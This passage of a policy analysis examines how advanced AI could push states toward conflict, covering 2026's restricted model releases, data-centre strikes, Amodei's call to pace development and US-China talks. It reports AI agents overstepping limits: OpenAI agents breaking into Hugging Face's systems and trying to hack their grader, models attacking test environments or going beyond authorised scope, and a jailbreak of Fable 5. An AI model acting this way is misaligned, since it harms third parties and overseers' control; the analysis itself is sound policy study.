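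Mazarr recommends roughly the opposite, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also keep up in AI development, learn as much as possible about Chinese projects, and hide, disperse and fortify its own. He hopes that an attacker who expected failure and retaliation would not try. Frelinger and Mueller rely on resilience for similar reasons.

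Mazarr's plan depends on his view that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, no state will face a single moment when it must attack or submit. He also reports that Chinese experts do not see such a moment approaching. If he is wrong about the pace, his plan would be less safe, because hidden projects would make a sudden leap harder to see. The plan also conflicts with itself, because the United States can't learn much about Chinese AI if China follows the same advice and hides it.

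Little in either plan concerns the commercial release of a model. MAIM targets internal deployment, so a company that withheld its strongest model for safety reasons could look to other countries just like one preparing to dominate.

### *Superpowers and AGI*

In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considered what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first. *Superpowers and AGI*, his report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, offers a framework for how either country might gain or lose power as AGI develops. The press concentrated on one part of the report, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented air strikes as his advice.

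The words TechRadar quotes from the report do not go that far. They read as a list of possibilities in order of risk, with a warning about the last. One option is to "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through infiltration or cyberattack, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. "The leading state" could describe either country. The "final option" is missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate.

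Stokes said at an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify military strikes or other extreme measures. His remarks come from a *South China Morning Post* account reproduced in Quick Luddite Notes' blog post *Look who wants to start another war!*. The assessment is sensible because it would make officials face the visibility problem before a crisis. But the newspaper's headline was about someone urging the United States to consider strikes, which would have given a Chinese official who read it a reason to protect or hide data centres.

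The scenario also differs from MAIM in two ways. First, the United States would be stopping China from getting AGI without accepting any limit of its own, so China would have no safer option. Second, the trigger would be AGI, a threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja reject as too vague to deter anyone.

### Attacks on data centres

Iran has already attacked data centres, though not to stop AGI. Kollars (2026) writes in *Data Center Warfare* that after the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East, hitting three Amazon Web Services sites. TechRadar reports that the strikes knocked some American military capabilities offline.

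The strikes support the claim that data centres are vulnerable, since a country much weaker than China hit several. They also suggest that in wartime a government may treat a company's computers as a fair target. Kollars expects the huge new AI campuses to become high-value targets too.

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres are much weaker evidence that a state would start a war to stop AGI. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and the sites it hit were within reach of its missiles and serve all kinds of customers. Neither account suggests that Iran was trying to delay a frontier model, or that it did. China would have to strike the American mainland to hit most of the computers that train American AI, which would mean attacking a nuclear power that was not yet at war with it.

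The attacks strengthen the case for protecting data centres. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (June 2026) lists physical attack among the most acute threats to them, alongside power failures and cyberattacks. It calls for federal security standards and, by 2030, at least $500 billion of extra investment in computing and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences. The defence spending, equal to 0.4% of the computing investment, might pay for better guards, monitoring and network security, but not for moving the industry's data centres underground, so they would probably remain exposed to a determined attack by China.

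## The restricted releases of 2026

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, foreign governments had little reason to want it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and officials in Washington and Brussels tried to get it. OpenAI delayed and restricted GPT-6 Astra a few months later. Whether or not these systems count as AGI, the events of 2026 partly test the expectations that governments would want the strongest AI and that laboratories would consider the risk of conflict when timing its release.

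### Who got Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws by 7 April, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair it before attackers had similar tools.

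Anthropic's main reason for holding the model back was the risk of misuse. It expected abilities like the model's to spread soon, perhaps to people with no interest in using them safely. It also wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", but that explains the decision to build the model better than the decision to hold it back.

US agencies wanted Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude without restrictions. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that some agencies asked to join the programme. In Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* (2026), a source close to the negotiations says that going without the model would be "a gift to China". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds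 that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If so, the government was using the model offensively, although Anthropic had shared it for defence.

The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security, and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that they also believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Newsquawk, relaying the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*, described a worry that more users would leave too little computing power for the US government. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios'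 *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the reports are right, some officials wanted fewer people to have Mythos partly so that the government could use more of it, which is a clear sign that they coveted it.

Outside the United States, Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test Mythos, while cyber agencies in continental Europe had to rely on what Anthropic published. The Dutch agency said it could hardly verify the impact of the flaws without technical details, according to Gizmodo. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Indian payment companies had asked for early access to check their own systems. *Nikkei* reported that Anthropic wanted to extend access to organisations in Japan.

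The European Commission asked Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos for weeks without success. Meanwhile OpenAI was sharing a cybersecurity model with the Commission, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco at the end of May to ask Anthropic again. Anthropic's position was that Washington had to approve any access for a foreign government, according to Quartz (2026). Days later Anthropic agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described as the first EU body to get the model. A month later, the Commission confirmed in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions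 over Claude Mythos access* (2026) that ENISA still did not have access because the US government had intervened.

China's interest is harder to document. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, summarising *The New York Times*, describes a closed meeting in Singapore at which a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access. They refused, and the news alarmed the US National Security Council. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. This inference is plausible, because governments often use such unofficial meetings to test each other's positions.

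### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for the general release of such a model. Anthropic later explained that it had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before launch.

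Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities immediately, so it switched both versions off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

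Researchers at Amazon had set this off by finding a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. But a person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer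 from releasing anything.

Anthropic's later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaken the technical case for the order. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, which comes from a Chinese company. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre also found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

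The order covered only foreigners, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well. This suggests a fear of hostile states, but export controls may simply have been the legal tool available. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who gave a broader reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Most likely officials feared foreign hackers in general, and Amazon's warning prompted them to act.

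To get Fable back on sale, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised to let government partners test its most powerful models and their safeguards before a broad release. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, more than 100 US companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, while ordinary customers and foreign partners were still waiting.

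The government has kept some influence over release. Nolan reports an administration official as saying that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government first, although Trump's executive order of 2 June had made government testing voluntary. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to only a few trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

Anthropic has since widened access. On 6 October it opened three tiers of access to advanced cyber capabilities for qualifying security professionals, and it released new versions of Fable and Mythos in November.

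### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included better protection for the model's weights.

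OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave Astra's abilities as one reason for more caution. The other was a July incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser. It combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In another test, it was supposed to exploit known flaws but also used two unknown ones.

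OpenAI warned that people might use Astra for attacks and that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. Unauthorised actions could also happen inside the laboratory, so OpenAI delayed parts of the model's training as well as its release. When it then tested the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding computers in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, and the test of unauthorised attacks covers only one kind of situation in which a model might attack.

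OpenAI considered this good enough to release Astra with its strongest cyber abilities restricted, and began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work; other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, even some unrelated to security.

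Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported at the end of September that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the previous version for staying within its scope, so success with one version was evidently a poor guide to the next.

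### What weighed most

| Decision | Reasons given or reported | What probably weighed most |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview (April) | Misuse; keeping a US and allied lead | Misuse |
| White House opposes wider access (spring) | Security; computing power for government use | Unclear, since the reports rest on unnamed officials |
| US government bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | A jailbreak; suspected Chinese access | Misuse by foreign hackers |
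| OpenAI delays Astra and limits its cyber features (August–September) | Misuse; unauthorised actions by the model; security of the weights | Misuse for the limits on users, unauthorised actions for the delays in training |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Unauthorised actions by the model | Unauthorised actions by the model |

Neither company said it held a model back to avoid provoking another state. Concern about rivalry between states came mainly from the US government, which wanted to keep the models from adversaries and, in June, from allies too. The "malicious actors" OpenAI worries about may include foreign intelligence services, but even then OpenAI fears what they would do with Astra, not a war over who has it.

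The companies may also have had reasons they did not publish. A model that is expensive to run is easier to offer to a few large customers, and calling a product too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. But neither motive explains why OpenAI, while competing with Anthropic for customers, would shelve a finished product weeks before its planned release.

### How far the five steps went

The first of the five steps from AI to war is the existence of a highly capable system. Mythos and Astra only partly meet this condition, as they are close to the "spiky" AI that Pruet and his co-authors described.

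Other states learned of the models' hacking abilities quickly because the companies announced them publicly. Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do two months before it sold anything comparable. To back up claims about flaws it could not yet reveal, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that anyone can calculate from a text but that does not reveal the text. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the details, a foreign government that has never used the model can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had those details in April.

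On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many included proofs in a form that a computer can check, and OpenAI cautioned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians in Beijing could verify the proofs themselves, so the Chinese government could be sure of what the model had achieved without waiting for its release, though it would learn much less about what the model could do for an army.

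The third step, that some government believed these systems would shift power decisively, is less clear. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, calling the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity the "fundamental fault line" between winners and losers in warfare. He was speaking for an ally that had lost access to Fable, and about weapons rather than AGI. The reported request in Singapore suggests that Chinese officials thought Mythos was worth having, but it doesn't show that they thought China's survival depended on it.

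Distrust, the fourth step, grew most visibly between allies. European politicians spoke of an American "kill switch". At the last step, the documented acts were requests, visits and lobbying. Chinese access was suspected but not proven. The most forceful act was an order from the US government to an American company.

One reason for this restraint may be that waiting did states little harm. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Under the logic of the commitment problem, a state expecting to catch up that soon has little to gain from a fight. So the events of 2026 are decent evidence that governments are eager to have powerful AI, but little evidence of what a government would do if it thought it could never catch up.

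### The case for restricting access

Anthropic's argument for restriction depends on the same forecast that others will soon have similar models and may release them without safeguards, so defenders need a head start. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April, attackers could have found some of those flaws first.

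Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. If the partners repaired 1,000 a month, for example, the first 10,000 would take ten months, most of the time Anthropic expected to have, and the partners would keep finding more. A head start of that length helps only organisations that are already at work. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need such tools, but by June it had invited about 200.

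Chatham House objects that governments cannot fully prevent a valuable technology from spreading, and that blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. It is more critical of excluding foreign safety institutes and allies, who would be useful in a shared emergency such as an AI-enabled financial crash. This argument about exclusion is a good one against the June order, which shut out cyber defenders in friendly countries, but it is weaker against the original programme, which Anthropic had just extended to organisations in more than 15 countries.

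### Boaz Barak's case against reserving AI for a few

In July 2026, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works for OpenAI, published a broader objection, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, on his blog Windows on Theory. He accepts narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, but he opposes reserving the best AI for governments and trusted insiders, because they could gain a large advantage over everyone else.

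In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers. Software companies neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive, and AI makes it cheap to fix bugs. A hospital that can't afford security staff could have AI agents monitor its network day and night. He grants that attackers may adopt the technology sooner, and Anthropic's programme is meant to cover the period before defenders catch up. He and Anthropic therefore disagree more about how long to restrict such models than about whether to restrict them.

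Barak also describes how restriction could end in war. In his scenario, people blame AI for job losses, public opposition slows data centre construction, and computing power runs short. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, partly because it wants the scarce computing power for itself. From then on, only laboratories and national security agencies use the best AI. Rumours of its growing powers spread, fed by an incident or two in which an internal model acts in the outside world without permission. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret push for superintelligence. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and strikes first.

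Parts of this scenario had already happened when he wrote, or happened soon after. In the spring, the White House reportedly worried about having enough computing power for its own use of Mythos, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. But the scenario depends on a lasting ban, and the ban on Fable ended within three weeks. China is also more likely to run a secret programme because of its beliefs about American laboratories than because of the products they sell.

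Barak proposes monitoring to counter misuse. He argues that a North Korean intelligence officer has little reason not to try an American model if the only risk is a refusal, but could lose the whole operation if detection is also a risk. Anthropic seems to agree to some extent, since it keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks. The threat of detection deters spies with something to lose better than it deters criminals who can open another account, and it doesn't deter anyone who has copied the weights and runs the model on their own machines.

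Barak also argues that if a model is reliable enough for national security work or for training its successor, a company should be able to make it safe for the public too. Those are the riskiest uses, and mistakes can go unnoticed where few people are watching. The argument is strong for unauthorised actions by a model but weaker for misuse, because a laboratory can vet and closely monitor a few hundred employees, whereas a public model may have a billion users. Barak concedes that internal and public use invite different attacks, but thinks good safeguards can deal with both.

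### Does exclusion make states build or steal?

The suspension of Fable led politicians across Europe to call for AI that no foreign government could switch off. The European Commission had already proposed a package on 3 June. Its targets are about €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, AI and software, and a tripling of the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The American order can't have caused the proposal, which came nine days earlier, but the Commission had by then spent weeks asking for Mythos without success.

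The calls to build are far from being carried out. The Commission has not decided who will pay. Nolan cites the economist Cristina Caffarra, who told *The Parliament* that the Commission, under pressure from Washington, had weakened the rules meant to favour European suppliers. The United States and China together have about 90% of the world's computing power for AI. Segal thinks it is unclear whether middle powers can realistically achieve AI sovereignty, and warns that they may never catch up if AI begins to improve itself. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, would rather see Europe work with friendly countries on smaller, more efficient models. She questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth an all-out race.

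A European competitor would not threaten the United States militarily, but it would add another team to the race, and in the Oxford model more teams can mean less caution. Excluding allies also reduces American influence over what they build. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab expects unilateral control to increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

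China was building its own models long before Mythos. Anthropic has never allowed people in China to use Claude, but many do anyway. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Chinese social media filled with impressions of Fable 5 as soon as it came out. People who want a good assistant therefore don't need to steal the weights. A government that wants Mythos for attacks would need a stolen copy or a Chinese equivalent to have the full model under its own control, because the public version blocks that kind of work and Anthropic can close any account it discovers. If Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months is right, a theft would save China less than a year, which may justify a covert hacking operation but would hardly justify a war.

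## Calls to slow down and the US-China talks of 2026

The release restrictions of 2026 slowed the spread of the strongest models but mostly did not slow their development. In September, Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow development too. Later that month, the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement, but he also wants the United States to hold China back, and it is not clear that Beijing will cooperate on those terms.

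### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and he feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the July break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

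Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when others first called for one. The models were so weak that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the company kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would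 continue throughout, but companies would spend more time making each model safe.

Neither of Amodei's reasons for slowing down is a fear of war between states. He brings up China to argue that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage in which he says that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. He argues that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

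### What Amodei wanted a lead for

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", where he looked forward to an "eternal 1991", Amodei wanted a lead for a more ambitious purpose. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises his "entente strategy". A coalition of allied countries would build AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to important chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a coalition with a superior, AI-enhanced military.

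In January 2025, Amodei (2025) wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to secure "a historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. Anthropic was still calling for a "commanding lead" in May 2026, but now partly because it hoped that democracies could avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party if they were far enough ahead by 2028.

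By September Amodei wanted to use some of the lead to work on safety, and to coordinate with the Chinese government without waiting for it to become democratic. The measures he supports have changed less. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, *We Must Pace the Frontier* supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's better one. In his November sequel, Amodei applauded the new incident channel with China and again insisted on export controls. He still called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

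Anthropic's CEO reconciles slowing AI development with keeping America ahead by trying to slow China as well. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his belief that measures to slow China, done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He expects AI to matter most geopolitically in those years.

### How much time a lead can buy

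Whether the plan can work depends on the size of the US lead over China. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China is about six or seven months behind. If that is right, the United States could slow down by about half a year in total under Amodei's rule, well short of the extra year or two he hopes for. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next main training run would use up about a fifth of that half year.

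But the rule holds only if China would keep going at the same speed, and the analysis gives reasons to doubt that it would. Chinese laboratories benefit from following closely behind American ones. They learn from the answers of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proven, and sometimes gain from leaks and spying. The analysis estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

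Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more, though not in proportion to the computers given up, because each step up in capability requires several times as much computing power as the last. If the factor were ten, for example, a company that gave up half its computers would fall behind by about 0.3 of a step. The analysis concludes that such limits would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States could regulate its own companies without a deal with China.

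This is encouraging for Amodei's second step, but delaying releases and limiting development would affect the risk of war differently. If a company delays its releases but continues its research, its best internal model moves further ahead of anything outsiders can test, so a foreign government would have more reason to suspect a sudden leap. Limits on development would make such a leap less likely. The weaker country would also lose less power in any one year, so it would gain less from a preventive attack.

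The measures to widen the lead have the opposite effect. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to them like "a closing window". China would also be negotiating while behind. If both countries halved their speed, a gap that China could close in six months at today's pace would take it twelve. Beijing could reasonably want something in return for accepting that delay, and tighter export controls would give it little reason to agree.

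Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei's essay doesn't do enough to support the claim about military domination. Drones require minerals, factories, engineers and an army that knows how to use them, he argues, and a higher test score doesn't supply these. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This second objection is partly unfair, since Amodei does say that Chinese projects might lose control. The objection about military domination is harder to answer. James Fearon's argument that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence also counts against the idea that a modest lead would let China dominate nuclear-armed democracies.

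### The answers from companies and governments

Some of the industry was already moving in this direction. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies, came out at the end of July, according to the writer Jasmine Sun on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast. Amodei took up its phrase in his essay. On the same podcast, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, objected that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

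Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he named two great risks: that humans might lose control of AI, and that one person or company might gain too much power. He also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal.

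Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company has an interest in a collective slowdown because its rivals would find it harder to catch up. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. In November Amodei asked for legislation that would bind his own company too, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues instead that Anthropic tries to lead the race so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead also makes them race harder.

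President Trump refused to slow down. According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, he said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". Altman answered indirectly by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

In an editorial, the Chinese state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global rule-making. Alberto wrongly attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping. The newspaper also quoted Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, who thought Amodei contradicted himself by asking for both China's cooperation and curbs on China in the same essay. Xiang is right about the contradiction, although a state newspaper was bound to dislike the essay.

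### Who promoted the race

The race narrative, summed up as "Whoever wins AI wins", is that the United States and China are racing to AGI and the winner will dominate. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the long-term risks of technology at Cambridge, as calling this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down*, which he wrote with three co-authors, including one who wrote the Transformer article, traces how technology companies used the narrative.

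Their evidence is what companies said and what they wanted at the time. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technology such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI invoked China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received one for $249 million in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

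Other companies used the story to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the technology industry's main trade group told senators in 2023 that too much regulation would undermine the United States. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI opposed limits on its use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America in the AGI race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay helped spread the idea of a decisive lead, started an investment fund soon afterwards. Transformer reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in the energy, chips and data centres that a race would require.

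This shows that many who told the story had something to gain from it, but the story may still be true and they may have believed it. Transformer allows that some were sincere. The companies also drew opposite conclusions. Amodei cites China in favour of export controls and has long supported regulating AI, while others cite China against regulation. The government also didn't just repeat what it heard from companies. Amadori and colleagues, who call the race largely a fiction, quote Axios reporters who found that Biden's officials privately calculated "every move" to stop China from getting ahead. Transformer argues, however, that technology executives and the foundations behind some think tanks had shaped those officials' views. One of these foundations is Transformer's own main funder, which makes it less likely that the article was written to please its backers.

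A further explanation, from the literature review *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, is that state officials and policy experts treat AI as a security matter from the start because they see its military uses as vital to national security. On this account, the government was already willing to listen to companies.

Wang has since changed his emphasis. In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, and he urged researchers to leave the "default path". That warning is hard to reconcile with racing to win an "AI war".

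### What China wants

China wants to be a leading power in AI. Its 2017 plan set the goal of world leadership by 2030, and in October 2018 Xi told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Brookings says China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence.

None of this shows that China is racing to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is concentrating on the most advanced models, while China is increasingly focused on putting AI to use at scale. Spending is consistent with this. Brookings reports that Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Lack of money and chips may explain part of the difference, so the spending gap is only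 moderate evidence of what China's leaders would do if they had more of both. Amadori and colleagues think the actual race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, argues that there are two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He is right that the rivalry is real, regardless of who profits from it. The United States and China restrict each other's technology, hack each other's networks and prepare for a possible war over Taiwan. But such a rivalry can last for decades, and either side can fall behind for a time and recover. The race narrative adds a point after which the loser cannot recover, and belief in that point, rather than the rivalry itself, would give a government a reason for preventive war. There is little evidence that Chinese leaders believe in such a point.

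They could come to believe the story, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may then feel compelled to race. There are signs of this among Chinese engineers. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. He expected AI to match his programming ability within a year, but kept working on it because he thought other companies would build it anyway. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

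The comparison is abhorrent, as the newsletter says, but the same kind of fear started the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner reasoned similarly about China. Liu concludes, more gently, that everyone should have open, cheap access to powerful AI. He is one engineer speaking only for himself, though online comments were overwhelmingly supportive and DeepSeek did not ask him to take the post down.

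### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Chinese and American officials discussed AI just before Xi's visit to the White House in late September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during consultations on the economy and trade. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line of communication about AI incidents, according to the White House account relayed in *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

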